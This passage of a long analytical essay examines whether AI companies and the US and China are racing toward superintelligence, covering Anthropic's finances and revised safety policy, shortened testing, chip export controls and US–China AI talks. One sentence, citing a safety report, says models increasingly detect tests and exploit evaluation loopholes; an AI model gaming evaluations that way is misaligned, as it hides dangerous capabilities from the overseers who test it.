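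According to Fortune (2026), Musk testified that year that OpenAI grew out of a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist". In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the laboratory released anything that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI has published. Musk also worried about keeping up with Google and Facebook. He thought announcing $100 million of funding would sound hopeless beside what they were spending, and he suggested $1 billion instead. In another email, quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that the project "needs billions per year immediately or forget it".

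OpenAI's founders later decided to create a for-profit company because they needed more money and talent to compete. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Altman testified that the other founders refused to let Musk control the company because they felt no single person should control AGI. Musk left the board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development and incorporated a competitor, xAI. He said he wanted to offer a third option besides OpenAI and Google.

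Musk and Altman both had reasons to shape their testimony. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk sued only once OpenAI was competing successfully with xAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and the jury sided with Altman. The 2015 emails are better evidence of motive because the two men wrote them as allies, years before the lawsuit.

Anthropic's founders were OpenAI researchers who left over concerns about safety and started their own company in 2021. No court has published their emails, so the evidence about their motives is mostly what they have said since. In Big Technology's 2025 profile *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, Amodei hopes that a bigger Anthropic will have more influence over the industry's direction. Even a careful company has to stay near the front of the industry to have that influence.

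All three companies fit what Tan calls the saviour premium, the belief that a race is safer if you win it. Each also added a competitor, which raises the risk in most of the models described earlier. Nobody knows whether AI would be safer today if Google had faced fewer rivals. Google might have moved more slowly, or it might have gained the monopoly that OpenAI's founders feared.

### A market with several strong companies

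The cost of computing is the most obvious reason to expect only a few AI companies to survive. Computing accounted for $7.3 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Training a model costs the same whether it attracts a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a company with more sales can spread that cost further. But generating each answer also uses computing, so AI is less of a natural monopoly than ordinary software, where another copy costs almost nothing.

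Success can also lead to more success, because revenue from one model helps fund the next and users reveal mistakes the company can fix. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A company that missed one or two generations could therefore lose the income it needed to recover. But the figure is also a reason to doubt that a lead lasts, since customers were mostly paying for new models. The advantage from user data is harder to judge, because business customers often forbid developers to train on their data and competitors can recover some of the benefit through distillation.

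AI that improves AI could make the market much more concentrated. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public, describes getting AI to improve itself, or "closing the loop", as the company's core business plan. By his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Its leaders could therefore expect a winner-take-all contest in the future even though today's market is nothing like one.

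Customers can now switch AI suppliers easily. Many businesses reach models through software that sends each request to whichever model they choose, so changing supplier may take little more than a new setting and some testing. Vercel, one such platform, provides some of the best recent figures on market shares. TechCentral.ie reports that open models processed more than half of the text on Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but that Anthropic still collected nearly two-thirds of the spending.

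Even if Anthropic's models had processed all the text that open models didn't, its customers would have paid roughly twice as much per unit of text as everyone else on the platform. Many developers therefore use cheap models for routine work but still pay heavily for the best one. Vercel's customers are software developers who chose a service that makes switching between models easy, so these shares may not apply to a bank with a long contract or to people who use ChatGPT at home.

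Comparing whole companies is harder. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* explains that it and OpenAI count sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through Amazon's cloud and Amazon keeps $20, one method records $100 of revenue and the other records $80. Anthropic reportedly uses the first method for some cloud sales, while OpenAI uses the second for some of its own. Market shares calculated from their published revenues would therefore overstate Anthropic's share relative to OpenAI's.

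AI prices have fallen very quickly, and AI companies have made price cuts that a company with a secure monopoly wouldn't need to make. Morningstar, an investment research company, estimates that the cost of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents by autumn 2026. OpenAI cut the price of one leading model by a factor of five in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by 20% in September. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

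A long price war could still leave fewer companies. Google and Meta can support their AI work with advertising, while Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from AI. Anthropic also relies on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing, and all three sell competing models and could favour their own. If one company does win the market, it may be the one that can afford to lose money the longest, rather than the one with the best model.

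So far, no company has stayed ahead for long. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in front but warned that its lead might not last, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic struggled against OpenAI over the following quarter, then had the best model again with Opus 5.5.

Google and Amazon also profit from Anthropic's success, because they own shares in it, supply its computers and resell its models. They therefore gain something even when it wins a customer from them. This reduces enmity, as defined in the earlier models, and should make them less willing to take risks to beat Anthropic. The evidence therefore suggests that first place is worth much more than third, but that third place is still valuable.

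### Booking computers before anyone knows who will win

Companies can spend too much even in a market with room for several. Suppose two companies expect customers to need 150 units of computing next year. The company with the better model will need 100 units and the other 50, and each is equally likely to have the better model. They have to book the units before they find out which company it is. A unit costs 1 to book and earns 4 if customers use it.

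Booking the second 50 units costs a company 50 and brings in 200 half the time, an average of 100. Both companies therefore book 100 units, and together they pay for 200 when customers need only 150. The winner makes a profit of 300 and the loser still makes 100, so both survive. The 200 difference in profit also gives each a reason to spend more on research, even though the other's spending may cancel out the benefit.

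Anthropic faces a similar choice, because it usually books computing 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter of 2026, customers wanted more computing than it had, so it bought another $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
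| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's operating loss is weak evidence of reckless spending. It includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a scheme that matches employees' donations to charity, and without that charge the company would have made an operating profit. Most of its much larger net loss of $23.3 billion arose because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable. By the end of June, Anthropic still had about $132 billion of the $141 billion it had raised since its founding.

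Anthropic's disclosed spending commitments are more revealing. They total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. About $70 billion is due within a year, which would use up all of Anthropic's revenue if revenue stopped growing. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third, the company would bring in more than $190 billion over the same year and could easily pay.

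Anthropic may be able to escape some of the later payments, but it must pay many of its largest suppliers whether or not it uses their computers. An earlier version of the filing listed at least $417 billion of commitments to rent chips and servers, and the total nearly doubled when cancellable and planned contracts were included. Anthropic could rent out the computers it doesn't need, which would reduce the waste in the example above. Anthropic itself has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with the AI unit of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

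These contracts don't by themselves show that Anthropic is racing, because a company with no rivals might sign similar ones if it had more customers than its computers could serve. The published figures don't separate computing for customers from computing for research, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $895 billion is meant to serve demand and how much to beat OpenAI. The plan to close the loop before competitors do is better evidence of racing.

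Whatever their purpose, Anthropic's computing contracts probably make it harder for the company to slow down. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic's costs are largely fixed while its revenue depends on how much customers use, so slower growth could strain its finances. If most revenue comes from recent models, delaying a new model by six months could reduce sales while costs stayed about the same. That the contracts discourage slowing down is an inference from the company's finances, and nobody has documented a case in which Anthropic skipped a precaution to pay for its computers.

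### Safety promises that depend on rivals

There is better evidence that competition has changed what companies promise about safety. In 2023 Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained this commitment, but the company replaced it in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update yet.

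Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. Semafor quotes an executive who told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic dropped a promise because of a race it expected, before that promise had forced it to fall behind.

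The policy now makes some commitments conditional on what competitors do. The first two situations in the table concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
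| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument too | To match or exceed their overall precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | No specific promise to delay |

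The last row is the most dangerous situation in the race models, and it may be the most likely one. If the top position on Epoch AI's index keeps changing hands about every seven weeks, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. This is not a commitment to pause, but it allows the company to be more careful than its policy requires.

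The second row makes more sense as a strategy, because in a trust dilemma such a promise can keep everyone careful as long as companies can see one another's precautions.

Competition may not fully explain the change. Anthropic says it found lists of specific controls too rigid for models that didn't yet exist. Its models were also approaching the old policy's thresholds. On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its latest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. The old policy might soon have required costly new safeguards. The new policy is also stronger in some ways, with regular public reports on risk and outside reviews of some of them.

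In April 2025 OpenAI added its own clause about competitors, which says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause at the time. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

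The clause is easier to defend for some dangers than for others. If a rival already sells a model that will help anyone write a computer virus, OpenAI's refusal to do the same protects fewer people, because criminals will use the rival's model. But if the danger is that a company loses control of its own AI, a second careless company may add to the risk, which would make the rival's carelessness a poor reason for OpenAI to lower its standards.

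### Less time to test

OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In April 2025, The Decoder described reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since then. Pressure to release sooner is a plausible cause, but OpenAI had also automated more of its testing, and later models often resembled ones it had already examined. The evidence that reviews became shorter is therefore stronger than the evidence that they became worse.

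Testing has become harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), produced with help from more than 100 experts, finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of their measures remain voluntary, so a company under pressure can shorten its tests even when longer ones are needed.

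Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't adopt similar ones. It also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Lawyers write such warnings to protect a company from lawsuits, so the warnings tend to cover anything that might go wrong. Anthropic's warnings show that it recognises a trade-off between speed and safety, but not how large the trade-off is.

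Experts outside the companies take the problem seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the following five years. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest severity score. On average, the experts saw a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual, and a 5% to 10% chance if they took practical precautions.

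In this study, "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, and the latter is far less severe than human extinction. Because the figures are experts' opinions about the future, they add little to the evidence on whether competition has already made AI less safe, though they suggest that experts think the danger is partly avoidable.

### What customers will pay for

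Competition can also reward safety. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. Anthropic's rapid growth is consistent with this, although customers may instead have liked how well its models write code.

His argument works best for failures that customers can see. A bank won't keep paying for a model that deletes its records or leaks its clients' details, so the developer has a commercial reason to prevent both. The bank has much less reason to pay extra for precautions against a global catastrophe, because it would get the same protection if somebody else paid. It also can't easily tell which developer's precautions are better. Market pressure could therefore make AI much more reliable in everyday use without making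 an intelligence explosion any safer.

Liability has a similar limit. The threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to avoid ordinary harms, but a company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it. Insurance might not cover the rest. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

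A reputation for restraint can also drive customers away. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases. It kept its position anyway, so companies don't always give in to the fear of losing business.

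Some companies have also held back their products. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a new model after it did poorly in safety evaluations. On 30 November, less than two weeks after selling its first shares to the public, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei announced the decision in an essay.

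These decisions are hard to explain if companies always put speed first. A company that withholds a model gives up revenue, and Anthropic did so when it had enormous bills to pay. But pausing a model's general release doesn't by itself stop the company from using it to build the next one.

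## Are the United States and China racing for superintelligence?

The United States and China compete over AI. Each limits what the other can buy, supports its own companies and looks for partners abroad. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, for example, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). A country could do all of this just to sell more software, but it is racing for superintelligence only if it speeds up because it expects the other to reach it first.

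### What would count as evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each can also have a more ordinary explanation.

| What to look for | What a state racing for superintelligence would do | Why another state might look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goals | Name superintelligence as the aim and a rival as the reason to hurry | Politicians exaggerate to win votes or funding |
| A dedicated programme | Pool chips and researchers in one project | Most governments pay for some AI research |
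| Spending | Put money into the largest models long before they could pay for themselves | Companies build data centres to serve customers |
| Denial of inputs | Keep chips and models from the rival, even at a high cost to trade | States restrict exports for many military and commercial reasons |
| Risk accepted for speed | Drop precautions it believes in because the rival might get ahead | It may think the dangers are small or the rules badly designed |

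The Manhattan Project would have met every test except the one for stated goals, because the US government kept its aim secret. Government actions on money, chips and rules are therefore better evidence than public statements.

### What the two governments say they want

President Trump has described AI as a winner-take-all competition. On 29 September 2026, he said that AI would have a winner and a loser and that "you're probably not going to have a second place". Mint's *Trump’s AI game plan* also quotes his promise never to stifle a technology that he expects to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The week before, he had said that the winner would gain a decisive global advantage, as Innocent reports in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (2026).

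It is less clear what Trump thinks the race is for. He dislikes the word "artificial" and calls all AI "super intelligence", a name he plans to make official. His term also covers chatbots such as America.gov, which helps people use government services and whose launch he spoke at that day.

The new name also appears in diplomatic texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of an agreement they reached that year. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" in otherwise very similar words. So when American officials talk about superintelligence, they may not mean AI that is far more capable than the best humans.

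The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, describes the prize differently, arguing that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That is a contest for customers and suppliers with no obvious end point.

The bipartisan US-China Economic and Security Review Commission was much more explicit. In November 2024 it called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to get the United States to AGI first. It described AGI as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence. But the commission only advises Congress and cannot start a programme itself.

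Chinese state documents are mostly about using AI. The State Council's August 2025 guidelines for the AI+ Initiative, China's main national AI strategy, cover science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. They call for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets with AI no more capable than today's.

In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators usually render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that does many jobs. Americans who read the translation can therefore make the same mistake as Chinese officials who take Trump's "super intelligence" literally.

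Chinese companies' aims are clearer. In September 2025, Alibaba's Eddie Wu presented a roadmap to superintelligence with three stages, in which AI learns from people, then acts for them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. He treated AGI as a certainty and only the starting point. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also said that his company's goal is AGI. These statements show that some powerful people in China want superintelligence, but they don't show that the government does. Wu also had a commercial interest, since Alibaba sells cloud computing and his speech presented it as a supplier for the whole process.

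### Has either country started a Manhattan Project?

The commission wanted the government to offer AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts and to give AI supplies the highest defence priority. The closest thing that followed was the Genesis Mission, a public programme with many corporate partners, which Trump launched in November 2025. In his order, he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the programme is meant to help the Energy Department's laboratories use AI and government data for scientific research. Its stated aims don't include building superintelligence.

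Zhu Songchun, a Chinese scientist, has made a proposal much like the commission's. He directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory founded in 2020. In 2023 he urged China to treat AGI as it had treated "two bombs, one satellite", the crash programme that gave the country nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. He made the proposal as a member of a national political advisory body, so, like the commission, he could recommend a programme but not order one.

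Rendall and colleagues observe that neither country shows the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. There are a few signs of movement in that direction. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025, for example, that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Even so, Transformer found that Beijing had made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. Since the largest models need enormous amounts of it, this is evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project.

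William Hannas and his colleagues at Georgetown University's CSET think such evidence can be misleading. They argue that Chinese laboratories are pursuing AGI by several routes, some inspired by the brain, and that Western analysts focus too much on large language models. If one of those routes needed much less computing power, we could infer little from the lack of a giant state data centre. That possibility makes China's efforts harder to judge, but it isn't evidence that they are about to succeed.

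The spending figures are stronger evidence of racing by the United States than by China. By Stanford's count, private investors put about $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and about $9 billion into Chinese AI. Alibaba's $53 billion, spread over three years, comes to about $18 billion a year. Anthropic alone has disclosed spending commitments of about $895 billion, though over a longer and less certain period.

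These comparisons understate the Chinese effort because private investment excludes much of the state's funding, including a $47 billion fund for the chip industry set up in 2024. They also reflect American export controls, which limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. Most of the American money comes from companies and investors seeking a profit. If spending shows a race for superintelligence, it is mainly a race among American companies.

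### Who may buy the chips

The US restrictions on chip sales to China are the strongest evidence that Washington is racing. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a generation or two ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the government banned the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them.

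Since then the policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. That summer it let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In early December the controls still covered the much stronger H200, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025), and Nvidia was lobbying to change them. Congress had just left a measure to limit such sales out of a defence bill. Within days, Trump agreed to allow H200 sales too.

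On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence.

If a government were sure that the loser of the race would get nothing, it would be unlikely to sell its rival such powerful chips for a share of the revenue. Supporters of the sales argued that exports would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers. This argument makes sense if the prize is the largest ecosystem, as in the AI Action Plan, but much less sense if the prize is superintelligence that may arrive within a few years.

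Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. A state sprinting towards superintelligence would take every chip it could get, whereas one preparing for a long contest might accept weaker models for now to avoid depending on an adversary. Bessent had a reason to play down the effect of the sales, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang had also been unsure in December 2025 whether China would accept the chips.

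China has denied inputs to the United States as well. In 2025, largely in response to American tariffs and export controls, it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for chipmaking equipment, motors and weapons. It suspended the broadest rules after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that October. The restrictions look more like bargaining tools than part of a plan to reach superintelligence first.

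Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, where American competitors can use them. If Beijing thought these models were close to giving it a decisive advantage, it would have an obvious reason to stop their release. But open models also help a country that is behind win users and attract outside developers, so publishing them isn't proof of restraint. A government order for the leading companies to keep their best models secret would be a clearer sign of racing.

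### Accepting risk for speed

Trump has openly cited competition as a reason to avoid restrictions. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September he worried about losing America's edge over China and suggested that winning would itself help address the risks. That suggestion resembles Tan's saviour premium.

On 29 September, Trump endorsed "self-regulation" and presented a one-page safety agreement with leading AI companies. The companies would set up internal monitoring and independent audits, but The Free Press Journal's *'He Is A Monster'* notes that the agreement has no legal force. Trump may not believe he is accepting much risk. In November he described AI as "almost completely good", with some bad elements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the models of racing, a leader with this view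 thinks a catastrophe is too unlikely, or not bad enough, to justify holding back, and would race even if he trusted China completely.

China has been more willing than the United States to regulate AI. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register many AI services before offering them to the public. These rules can delay a product, though they mostly concern political content. An official safety framework from September 2025 discusses the loss of human control over AI, but it is voluntary. Chinese developers have also published less about catastrophic risks than the leading American ones. China's rules show that the government is willing to slow companies down, but not that it would slow the development of a more powerful model for safety reasons.

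Chinese officials' criticism of "vicious competition" is weaker evidence against a race than it sounds. The Politburo used the phrase in July 2024 for destructive rivalry between companies within China, such as price wars. A year later Xi asked whether every province needed its own AI and computing projects, and economic planners then promised to prevent disorderly competition in AI. A government that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would also want to stop its provinces from spreading scarce chips across underused data centres.

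Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang addressed competition between countries more directly in Davos in January 2025. He warned against disorderly competition and said that nobody could press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes worked. His remarks suit a country that is behind, since it would gain if the leader slowed down, but they could still be sincere.

### Did Americans invent the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the 2018 assessment of AI race rhetoric, argues in *The most dangerous fiction* that China isn't in the race many Americans describe. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

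Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They compare the technology industry's lobbying with earlier exaggerations of foreign threats by groups that had privileged information and something to gain. The US Air Force's estimates during the missile gap would be an example. They add that China isn't *obviously* racing, "at any rate in public".

Others think China is also trying to build superintelligence. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that called for a Manhattan Project, said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, although the commission's report offered little evidence of this. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". China's 2017 plan does set 2030 as the date for becoming a world leader in AI, but that is a much broader goal, which a country could achieve with better factories, robots and medical software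 without building superintelligence.

A stronger argument for this view is that Beijing can redirect companies quickly. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that China used its crackdown on internet platforms to push them towards core technologies such as AI. If the leadership decided that superintelligence was possible and decisive, it could make Alibaba's roadmap a national project without winning a vote or persuading shareholders, and it might not announce the decision. The public record is therefore better evidence of what China is doing now than of what it might do next year.

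Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that there was no Chinese state race for superintelligence when he wrote, and no public evidence since then clearly shows one. China has passed up chips, published its models and set targets for adoption. But his claim is too strong if it means that nobody in China contributes to the race narrative. Wu, Liang and Zhu chose their goals themselves. Chinese state media and commentators also talk about a global AI race, and Asia Times reports that they believe Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

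The American government isn't consistently racing for superintelligence either. Trump talks as if it were, but his administration has no dedicated programme to build superintelligence and has allowed powerful chips to be sold to China. The clearest evidence of racing comes from American companies. They mention China when they ask for money or lighter rules, but they lose customers mostly to one another.

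### The September summit and what followed

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed (South China Morning Post, 2026). Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai published a commentary welcoming the meeting for bringing AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. An earlier attempt at talks had achieved little. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but regular talks on AI didn't follow.

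When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two countries formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. According to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

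A few days later, Trump explained why he hadn't wanted to go further: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Mint, *Trump vows to never stifle AI*). By 2 October, The Star's headline, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), contrasted his position with the progress at the summit.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large lead can make a country more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway. Trump draws the opposite conclusion, that the leader has nothing to gain from cooperation. That would be reasonable if losing to China were the only danger, but if American AI could also cause a catastrophe, the leader would have as much to gain from safety as anyone else.

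Bessent was more positive about the talks. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions.

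Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and in starting any major military operation. This goes beyond the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, but it is less formal. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned it.

The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This wording could cover much more than weapons, but it doesn't commit either country to anything specific.

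Even on weapons, the agreement leaves much undecided, because a commander who approves every target an AI recommends is still involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless somebody defined which decisions humans must make. Neither the September texts nor Bessent's account of the November meeting includes a limit on how powerful an AI system either country may build.

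The talks are therefore compatible with a race. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 and went on building nuclear weapons for decades. A channel for incidents could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company during a badly designed test, for example, Washington might take it for an attack. A quick, believable explanation could keep Washington from starting a new programme or responding with military force. But officials would have to admit an embarrassing failure to a rival, and nobody yet knows whether they would.

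### Rivalry as a reason not to regulate

Rivalry with China already affects American domestic policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China. The ban didn't become law, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

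Abiri argues that deregulating to get ahead makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and he rejects all three: that the lead would last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer.

On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Later measurements also put China only months behind. With a gap this small, giving up a lasting safeguard for a brief advantage is unwise. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that a few months might matter enormously during one. The rapid spread of AI also weakens the case for purely national rules. If a Chinese open model can match today's American models four months from now, an American rule may delay a danger by only four months.

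Some rules avoid this problem because they apply to what people do with AI. Abiri mentions the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from obtaining the ingredients for a biological weapon no matter which country's model helped them. Such a rule doesn't slow AI developers, so competition with China is no reason to drop it.

His evidence that regulation costs little comes largely from environmental law. One review that he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner inventions. But a cost that is small for a steel company over ten years could be large in a contest that turns on months, so much depends on what exactly a rule delays. Suppose the United States is four months ahead and China's pace doesn't change:

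- If a rule holds back the public release of each new model for 30 days of testing, the developer can keep using the model for research. It loses some sales, but the research lead stays at four months.
- If the rule takes up a tenth of the developers' research effort, they lose 1.2 months of progress a year. The lead disappears after 40 months.
- If nobody may use a new model even internally for 30 days, and each model is needed to build the next, two new models a year mean two lost months. The lead disappears after two years.

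These losses would be smaller in practice, because Chinese developers learn partly by imitating American models, so they would slow down somewhat too. But the last two cases show that Abiri's opponents are partly right, because the rules that would do most to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion are also among those most likely to reduce an American lead.

There is a serious security case for keeping an American lead in AI. Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead. A defender with better AI can find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would also let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the extra time on safety. Dario Amodei, who wants stronger regulation, agrees that the country must keep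 its lead.

Aschenbrenner's argument supports safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has announced its pursuit of global AI dominance but shown little concern about whether superintelligence is properly aligned. A president who refuses to slow down because America is ahead would presumably also refuse if it were behind, so he would never use a lead to make time for caution.

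Abiri's phrase "mutually assured deregulation" also implies that both countries give up safeguards because of each other. There is much more evidence of this in the United States than in China. China's State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. However, it has kept adding narrower rules, and it hasn't said that it left the law out because of American competition.

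Deregulation is also only one way to protect a lead. A government can require companies to guard their models against theft, or restrict chip exports, without reducing testing. In December 2025 the Trump administration attacked state AI laws in the name of beating China, but it also agreed to let China buy better chips. If preserving the lead had been its main concern, it would have had more reason to stop the chip sales than the state laws.

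## What could make racing less attractive?

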